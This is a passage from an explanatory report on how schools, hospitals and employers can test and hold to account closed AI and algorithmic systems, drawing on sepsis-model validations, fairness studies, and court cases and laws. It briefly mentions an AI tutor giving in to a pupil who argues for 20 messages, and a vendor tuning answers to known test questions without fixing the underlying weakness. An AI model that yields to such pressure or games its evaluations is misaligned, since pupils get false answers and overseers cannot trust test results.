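A district can run a useful black-box test with a few teachers and a spreadsheet. Before the district buys the tutor, the teachers write 200 questions from the curriculum, each with an agreed answer and a source. Most are ordinary, but 50 cover subjects where the tutor is likely to be weak, such as the town's history. Some contain a false assumption, such as "Why did the strikers burn the mill?" A few have no known answer, and for these "I don't know" is marked correct.

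The teachers should agree beforehand how many errors would rule the product out, since people easily excuse errors in a product they already like. They should use an ordinary pupil account, so that their questions pass through the same system prompt and filters as a pupil's. Because the answers vary, they should ask each of the 200 questions five times. Marking the 1,000 answers at half a minute each takes a little over eight hours.

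Paired prompts test for bias using two requests that are identical except for one detail about the pupil, such as her first name or a remark that she has just arrived from another country. A teacher who does not know which version produced each answer marks it for accuracy, difficulty and encouragement. Pairs are needed because a biased answer can look reasonable on its own, as happened in Common Sense's tests of assistants for teachers.

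Some differences arise by chance, so the district needs many answers to each version, spread over many different requests. Suppose the tutor gives a full explanation in 80 per cent of 200 answers to one version and 70 per cent of 200 answers to the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 50. The district could learn almost nothing from a gap between 80 and 77 per cent. If the teachers try dozens of details, they should repeat any comparison that shows a gap, because a few will show one by chance.

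The district then repeats the test after every update the vendor announces, and asks 20 of the questions every week to catch unannounced ones. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes something similar for city governments, which would turn residents' concerns into stored tests and rerun them on later versions. Under this approach, the families' complaint about the mill fire would become a permanent question. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying weakness. The vendor can read the district's questions in its own logs, so the teachers should replace some of them each time.

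If the tutor passes, the district knows that this version met its standard on these questions. Like any targeted check, the test does not estimate how often the tutor gives pupils wrong answers. It also does not show whether pupils learn anything. Because it uses single questions, it misses what happens when a pupil argues with the tutor for 20 messages until it agrees with her.

A failed test is easier to act on, because the district could keep the tutor out of the lessons where it did badly. One city restricted its drones in a similar way.

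### How hospitals checked a vendor's claim

The Epic sepsis model shows how a buyer can use its own records to test a system. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems sells the electronic patient record system that more than half of US hospitals use. Its model calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although few outsiders had tested it.

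In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays in the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. They left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

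Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not. Random ranking would score 0.5, and perfect ranking would score 1. Epic's documentation gave figures of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, but the researchers found 0.63.

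Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model raised alerts for 18 per cent of patients, that 12 per cent of its alerts were right, and that it missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. This means that in every 100 hospital stays, it flagged 18, about two of which involved sepsis, and missed about four other sepsis cases.

Epic disputed the result and said that it had built the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the researchers used diagnostic criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare, while Epic based its definition on treatment and care related to sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*,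 the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong" and was only using another definition. The difference in definitions explains some of the gap between the results, but a hospital reading Epic's figure would have had no reason to suspect it.

A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults found that the sepsis model looked accurate partly because it was picking up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). An alert that comes after a doctor has started treatment is of little use.

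Results elsewhere varied. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found it little better than random alerts in two county emergency departments. A mediocre model can still help if staff respond well to its alerts. *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Siwicki) describes a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland in which Epic's warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

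#### What changed afterwards

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and hospitals could now tune the model on their own patients' records. Epic said that definition had not existed when it developed the first model, so the criticism may not have been the only reason for the change.

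Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. To compare alerts, they set each version's threshold so that it caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
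| Share of flagged encounters that involved sepsis | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

This time the results roughly matched Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. But the threshold score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts. At Michigan, the researchers excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. All four systems had tuned the model beforehand, so the study cannot show how it performs without tuning.

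The choice of measure can also change how accurate a system appears. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from June 2026, reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay is scored as a whole, and 0.62 when every prediction is scored separately. When scored by prediction, the model produced about 24 false alerts for each true one. A buyer who sees a single accuracy figure should ask whether the vendor scored stays or individual predictions.

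The researchers needed only the model's scores and the hospitals' records of who became ill, not access to the model's workings. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the corrected second version for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

Most hospitals don't have university researchers to call on. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. Hospitals that had healthier finances or belonged to larger hospital systems were more likely to test. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything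 from a study like Michigan's to a brief check in a spreadsheet.

### Corrections applied only to the outputs

An institution that finds bias in a closed system may try to correct the outputs itself. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for early warning systems, which identify students who are unlikely to finish their course so that advisers can offer help. They used records from a public college in Ontario, Canada, where a commercial platform had chosen the model and staff could see little of how it worked.

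The researchers could not experiment on the college's live system, so they built a replica of the same general type. To simulate the limits of a vendor contract, they did not let themselves inspect, change or retrain it. Their data covered 168,550 students in their first semester. They used half the records to train the replica and a quarter to adjust its probabilities and set up the corrections, which left 42,138 for the final test.

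In this study, a positive is a prediction that the student will succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student who never appears on an adviser's list, and a false negative is a student who takes up an adviser's time but would have succeeded anyway. Before any correction, the replica predicted success for 91.6 per cent of international students and 75.6 per cent of domestic ones.

McConvey and colleagues applied six published methods, adapting several of them. They ran each one separately for age, gender and residency (whether a student was domestic or international).

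| Method | What it does | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Moves a single cut-off for everyone | Domestic students predicted to succeed rose from 75.6 to 79.4%; most other figures moved little |
| Decoupled classifiers | Adjusts the scores separately for each group | Changed 23 predictions for age and none for gender or residency |
| Reject option | Changes borderline predictions in favour of the smallest group | Widened the residency gap: 92.1% of international and 71.3% of domestic students predicted to succeed |
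| Modification with bias scores | Flips predictions until the gap between groups is small enough | Nearly closed one gender gap, but the share of struggling women it missed rose from 56 to 84%, and of struggling men from 41 to 73% |
| Bias mitigation | Uses a substitute model to find and correct apparent bias against the smallest group | Changed 706 predictions for residency, all for international students; the share of struggling ones it missed rose from 56 to 77% |
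| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a cut-off for each group so that about half are predicted to succeed | Brought the groups close together by flagging about half of all students |

Some trade-off was unavoidable, because mathematicians have proved that when groups succeed at different rates, no method can equalise the meaning of a score, both kinds of error and the share of positive predictions at once. More surprisingly, two of the six methods, reject option and bias mitigation, favoured international students, who were already ahead. Both methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, and the college had fewer international students than domestic ones. Being favoured was also bad for any international student who was struggling, because a prediction of success took her off the adviser's list.

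That failure came partly from how the researchers wrote the two programs. When they defined the disadvantaged group as the one with the lowest rate of predicted success, reject option narrowed the residency gap from 16.1 percentage points to 8.6, although it missed more struggling domestic students than before. Bias mitigation changed nothing. A college that knew its students could choose a better definition for reject option, but only if someone noticed that the program included a definition of the disadvantaged group.

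McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that make the figures on a dashboard look fairer while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. In the clearest example, one method nearly closed a gender gap by predicting success for nearly everyone, which made women and men who went on to succeed almost equally likely to receive a correct prediction. Flagging half the students is no better in practice, because in the researchers' example of 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

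The very small groups gained least. Only 42 students in the test set belonged to the "unknown gender" category, which mixed non-binary students with those whose gender the college had not recorded. Among students who would succeed, the replica correctly identified 67 per cent of this group, compared with more than 90 per cent of women and men. No method reliably raised the group's figure.

All the data came from one college, and McConvey and colleagues cannot confirm that their replica's predictions match the live system's. They expect the general patterns to recur elsewhere, but not the exact figures. The college's definition of failure is also crude, since it includes students who transferred to another institution or ran out of money. The study is still good evidence that an institution can make things worse by correcting outputs it does not understand. It also shows that any college with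 records of who finished can check for this by counting the struggling students its system missed.

### When the law requires an audit

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use software that scores or screens job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

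The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Its main measure, the impact ratio, is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the women's ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 that US employment lawyers often use as a warning sign. The law does not require an employer to drop a tool with a low ratio. The audit also doesn't have to show that the tool picks good employees, so a program that chose applicants at random could pass.

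In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer with no published audit might therefore be breaking the law, using no such tool, or treating its tool as outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which it is. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results had found a reason not to publish.

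The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants who get no notice cannot know that software rejected them.

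A similar law for schools would need a clear trigger, such as pupils' use of any AI product, and an official who checks without waiting for a parent to complain. It would also need a better test, because an AI tutor that made up local history equally often for every ethnic group would pass an audit like New York's.

Local Law 144 places the duty on employers, but 2026 laws in Illinois and California deal with auditing the developers of the models. An auditor inside a developer could in principle examine training records and internal test results that a school will never see. How much this helps a school depends on what the auditor may publish and whether the report identifies the versions it covers. A district that knows which model its tutor uses could look up the report and ask the vendor about any weakness it describes. But an audit of the developer does not examine what the vendor added,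 and it is unlikely to include a question about a mill fire in 1871, so the district would still need its own 200 questions.

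## Who the law holds to account

Courts and regulators can ban a system, make its supplier open its files and order compensation for the people it harmed. An audit may show that the system makes mistakes, but it gives nobody those powers. When a system is closed, courts and regulators have to decide whether an institution may rely on something it cannot explain, what the supplier must disclose, and who pays for any harm. Few of the leading cases concern classrooms, and the most useful one for teachers was about their employment.

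### Whether an institution may rely on a system it cannot explain

From 2011, the Houston Independent School District in Texas judged many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much chance could have affected it. The result put each teacher in one of five bands, with a score of −2.01 rated "well below" the expected level and a score of −1.99 rated "below" it.

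In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in each of three school years between 20 and 25 per cent of that group left. The teachers could not check their scores, because SAS treated its methods as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. The district admitted that it neither verified the scores nor paid anyone else to. It told teachers that it could not correct one person's score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change their colleagues' scores.

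The teachers' union and several of its members sued. The US Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking a person's property without due process, meaning a fair procedure, and a public school teacher's contract counts as property. A district that wants to dismiss a teacher must therefore give the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), found that Houston's teachers had no meaningful way to show such errors. Even the union's expert, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, had failed to reproduce the scores.

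The court relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeal court overturned the dismissals because the laboratory samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. The court agreed with Houston that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to SAS's secrets, but concluded that the district could not then base such serious decisions on them. The remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

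The teachers' victory was narrow. The court let the due-process claim go to trial but did not decide it, and its only concern was whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. The teachers also argued that EVAAS was a bad measure of teaching, but they lost on that point because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A district that used a crude formula every teacher could check might have won the whole case.

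The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. The union expected this to end the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. Education Week (2017) counted the case among more than a dozen that teachers' unions filed around the country at about the same time.

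#### A secret score with warnings attached

A year earlier, a court had allowed an equally secret score in a criminal case. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision. In ruling out probation, the judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and a high-risk score from a program called COMPAS. Loomis objected to the program's use of gender and argued that he could not challenge the score because the program's maker would not reveal how it weighed his answers.

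The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld the sentence. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers it listed, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and he could argue that other facts made the score misleading. But the court restricted how judges could use COMPAS. They may not use the score to set the length of a sentence or to decide whether to imprison someone, and it may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any report containing a score must also carry four warnings:

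- the maker has refused to disclose how the program weighs its factors;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- some studies question whether it rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk;
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

*Algorithmic Injustice*, a law review article, criticises the ruling for failing to protect Loomis's right to due process. The warnings are a weak protection, because a judge who reads them learns that the score may be wrong but not by how much or in which direction. The limit on the score's role is also hard to enforce. The sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and nobody can test that. In the court's defence, judges have long relied on intuitions that no defendant can inspect, and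 Loomis could at least correct the number of arrests if it was wrong.

The two rulings can be reconciled by looking at how much influence the secret score had in practice and whether the person could check enough of it to find a mistake. Houston also claimed that a teacher's score was only one factor in a dismissal hearing, but the court said it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could ignore the figure the district itself used to define an ineffective teacher. A school would be closer to Wisconsin's position if it used an AI tutor's assessment as one piece of evidence in placing a pupil and showed the family the answers behind it, and closer to Houston's if it moved every pupil below a secret cut-off into a lower set.

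#### The European right to an explanation

European law gives people a more direct right to ask how certain automated decisions were made. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good. She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

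In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person subject to an automated decision has a genuine right to an explanation. However complex its system is, the organisation must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not use it to contest the decision. Telling her how much the result would have changed if facts about her had been different might be enough.

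Trade secrets do not automatically override the right either. A company that wants to withhold something must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also prevents member states from keeping a general rule that trade secrets always take precedence, as Austria had done. The court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), points out that national courts still have to settle individual disputes.

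This arrangement deals with a problem the American cases left open. Houston's teachers could stop the district from using the score but could not have it examined, and Loomis could do neither. The European right, however, covers only decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It would help a pupil whom an algorithm had refused a college place, but not one to whom the tutor had told a false story about a fire, because telling the story was not a decision about her.

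### What suppliers must disclose

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives institutions a right to information before anything goes wrong. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these are systems intended to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes (including to steer a pupil's learning), judge what level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in tests. The Act also bans systems that infer pupils' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

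| Who has the duty | What the Act requires | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Give vendors documents on the model's abilities and limits, including information on the type and origin of its training data | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones |
| Developer | Publish a summary of the training content | The same dates |
| Vendor of a chatbot | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | August 2026 |
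| Vendor of a high-risk system | Supply instructions covering accuracy, known weaknesses, human oversight and logs; design the system so that people can oversee it | December 2027 |
| Institution using a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, appoint capable people to oversee it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months | December 2027 |

The instructions would be more useful to a school than the documents about the model. A vendor must state how accurate its system is and describe known circumstances that could make it less accurate. If the vendor of a high-risk AI tutor knew that its product invented local history, it would have to tell the district. Vendors now often leave questions about accuracy and known problems unanswered, as American cities have found.

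In return, the Act requires institutions to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in doing it. On paper, this prevents a school from making a teacher responsible for a system she cannot stop. But the Act cannot ensure that she will notice the system's errors, and studies of oversight suggest that she would miss many. Institutions must also keep logs, but only those under their control, and an AI tutor's conversations are usually on the vendor's computers. The vendor has a similar duty to keep the logs it controls, but the Act does not require those logs to contain every word the tutor wrote.

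These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that. For uses such as education and employment, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. Schools may have to wait longer for the duties to cover systems they already use. The 2024 text gave suppliers and public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, unless someone significantly changed the design first.

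The same amendments softened a duty that already applied to every institution using AI. Schools previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The EU reasoned that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones. This is a fair point about a small business with a chatbot, but a school that expects teachers to answer for an AI system has a stronger reason to train them. The law firm COBALT notes that the delay did not cover the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

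#### Summaries of the training data

Of the Act's requirements, the developer's public summary comes closest to revealing what a model was trained on. The European Commission, which enforces this duty, published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the internet domains from which they took the most content, normally the top 10 per cent. They describe licensed and other private data only in general terms. The history teacher might learn from the list that the model was trained on content from a particular newspaper's website, but not whether that content included the article about the mill.

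The leading developers had not published such summaries by March 2026, but they did not necessarily break the law. Developers have until August 2027 to publish them for models already on the market, and the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules before August 2026.

California's law on training data, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to publish a summary of the data they used. The summary must cover 12 kinds of information, including whether copyright protects the data, whether they contain personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use also counts as a developer, and tuning can be a substantial modification. The tutor's vendor might have to publish a summary if it had tuned the model, though it could argue that a product sold to one school district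 is not for the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that posted short, general descriptions when the law took effect in January 2026. It is unclear whether such descriptions comply, because the law requires a "high-level" summary without defining how detailed that must be. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through general consumer law.

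Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law just before it took effect. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak, which would violate the Constitution's protections of property and free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its supposed secrets too vaguely. The judge did not settle whether the law is constitutional. If xAI wins, states will struggle to require more detailed disclosures.

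#### Whether suppliers control what others see

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada argue in *Reclaiming transparency* (2022) that laws of this kind replace transparency with something weaker. They distinguish disclosure, where outsiders see the documents or data, from communication, where whoever keeps the material secret describes it. A supplier that writes the description decides what to include, and outsiders cannot check whether it is accurate. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada fear that explanations will make the secrecy seem acceptable, because people given an explanation may no longer think they need to see anything else.

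Their example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people from migrant backgrounds. Wrongly accused families faced bankruptcy and lasting damage to their mental health, and the state took thousands of children into care. When victims challenged the system, officials told them they could not access the data the algorithm had used, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

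Busuioc and colleagues objected to the Commission's proposal, and the final Act addresses part of their objection. Regulators can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and in some circumstances its source code. They can also fine a company that gives them misleading information. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling adds another outside check, since a company can no longer simply declare that its explanation would reveal a secret. Raw disclosure does not help everyone, as the judges recognised when they refused to accept a formula as an explanation. Busuioc and colleagues argue, however, that citizens do not have to interpret the documents alone, because journalists, academics and campaigners can do it for them.

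The reply in defense of the Act is adequate when a regulator investigates, but much less so for a school, which receives the vendor's own instructions and usually won't know whether they are true. Regulators must keep company secrets confidential, so even an inspector who found the tutor's weakness in local history might not be free to tell the district everything. The objection is strongest for training data, because the public gets a summary that nobody outside the company can easily compare with the original. It matters less for accuracy, because a district can test the tutor and see whether the vendor's figure is plausible.

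### Who pays for the harm

An injured person may want more than money. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. It also gives a reason why the company at fault is hard to find. Different inputs can produce the same output, so nobody can reliably trace a bad answer to its source. A claimant who had to identify the faulty part before anyone paid would often get nothing. The most important legal developments spare claimants some of that work.

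#### The institution answers for its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could book at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In its defence, the airline suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

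In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected this argument. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

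Moffatt had to show only that the airline had offered the chatbot to customers and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. He did not have to show who had built it or why it was wrong. The decision binds no other court, and Air Canada had provided no evidence about how the chatbot worked. But the reasoning is ordinary negligence law, and a school would have trouble escaping it. If the tutor gave a pupil the wrong deadline for a scholarship and she missed it, her case would resemble Moffatt's. Unlike Air Canada, the district might reply that it had warned her to check.

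#### The vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has a disability. He sued Workday itself, arguing that its screening tools discriminated on all three grounds.

US discrimination laws mainly cover employers, but they also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue because Workday might be such an agent. Mobley had plausibly claimed that employers had handed Workday the job of deciding whom to reject, which they traditionally did themselves. A company that only sells spreadsheet software would not become an agent when an employer used it to sort applicants. In May 2025 the judge provisionally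 allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. The group could be very large, since Workday had said in a court filing that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

Both rulings were preliminary. Neither decided that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated against anybody, and the judge can still break up the group after seeing more evidence. But the case has already weakened the standard defence that a vendor only supplies a tool and the customer makes the decisions. If the argument succeeds, vendors will have a strong reason to test their products for bias and keep the results. Employers would remain liable too, so an applicant could sue whichever party held the evidence.

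The argument does not transfer easily to schools, because it depends on laws that mention agents and on a decision that the employer delegated. No comparable US law makes anybody liable for teaching false history. The main federal law against racial discrimination in schools applies to bodies that receive federal money, normally the district and not its vendor.

#### Software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on the supplier's computers. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if it took reasonable care. The maker of a component, such as the model inside an AI tutor, can also be liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after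 that date.

Suppose an AI tutor tells a pupil that two cleaning chemicals are safe to mix, and she mixes them and burns her lungs. She would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but the directive helps her in three ways.

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court must protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees them.
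2. If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if she shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned.
3. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely. The court then presumes it.

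The vendor can rebut each presumption with evidence. In the Horizon cases, by contrast, the presumption favoured the computer, and the subpostmasters had to rebut it. A vendor cannot avoid liability by blaming an update it controlled or by putting a disclaimer in its terms.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A pupil who learns something false has suffered none of these. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue for other harms that AI causes, but withdrew it in 2025.

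It is also unclear whether a chatbot's words can make it defective. The directive counts software as a product, but not information. In 2021, the Court of Justice applied the older rules to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the paper it was printed on. The tutor's vendor could similarly argue that a dangerous answer is separate from the software. The pupil would reply that a tutor exists to generate answers, so a dangerous answer is a failure of the software. Her argument seems better, because a newspaper can work properly even if a column in it is wrong, but courts have not yet decided the point.

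### The mill fire in court

Neither American nor European law would stop the district from using an AI tutor that it cannot explain. The Houston ruling protects people from losing something, such as a job, because of a secret calculation, and the pupils lost nothing of that kind when they read that strikers had burned the mill. The European right to an explanation does not apply either. Both could apply if the tutor also graded pupils and the school used the grades to place them.

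The families have a better claim to information than the teacher. In the US, federal law lets parents inspect their child's education records, including those a company keeps for a school. It is unclear whether a chatbot conversation counts as one. In the EU, parents could ask for a copy of their child's personal data, which would probably include what she typed and at least some of the replies. Neither right extends to other children's conversations, so the families still could not find out how many pupils had read the story. A US public records request might also fail. Houston refused requests for SAS's methods partly on the grounds that it did not have them.

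If the district were in the EU, the vendor's duties after December 2027 would depend on what the tutor does. A program that only answered questions would probably not be high-risk. This tutor also sets exercises, and it is probably high-risk if it chooses them by evaluating the pupil's earlier answers. The vendor makes the first assessment itself, and may claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. The 2026 amendments simplified what a vendor must register when claiming the exemption, but authorities can still ask to see its reasoning. This leaves a vendor some room to avoid the duties by understating what its product does.

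The families are unlikely to receive any money under either system. American courts have mostly rejected claims for bad teaching since 1976, when a California court refused to compensate a young man who had left high school barely able to read. Judges have found it too hard to define competent teaching or to separate its effects from everything else in a pupil's life. A physical injury would be different. US law on chatbots as products is still developing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, but only insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

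The history teacher is therefore in little danger of paying damages herself. If someone won a claim, her employer would normally pay for what she did in the course of her work, and the EU's AI Act places its duties on the institution, not individual staff. Her main risk is discipline. A note on her file would probably be too minor to count as a loss of property under the US Constitution, so she would have to rely on her contract, her union and the district's own procedures. In Europe, if the tutor were classed as high-risk, she could point out that her employer had to give her the training and authority to oversee it. That argument might help her at a hearing, but nobody has tested it.

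If the district tried to dismiss her, and she had a contract that counted as property, she would have a stronger argument. The district would have to tell her its reasons in enough detail for her to answer them. If it claimed that she had ignored repeated errors in the tutor's conversations with her class, the logs would be the main evidence of what the tutor had written and what she could have seen. She could argue that, like the air traffic controllers whose samples were gone, she could not defend herself without the logs. A court might well agree, but she could make this argument only if she faced dismissal.
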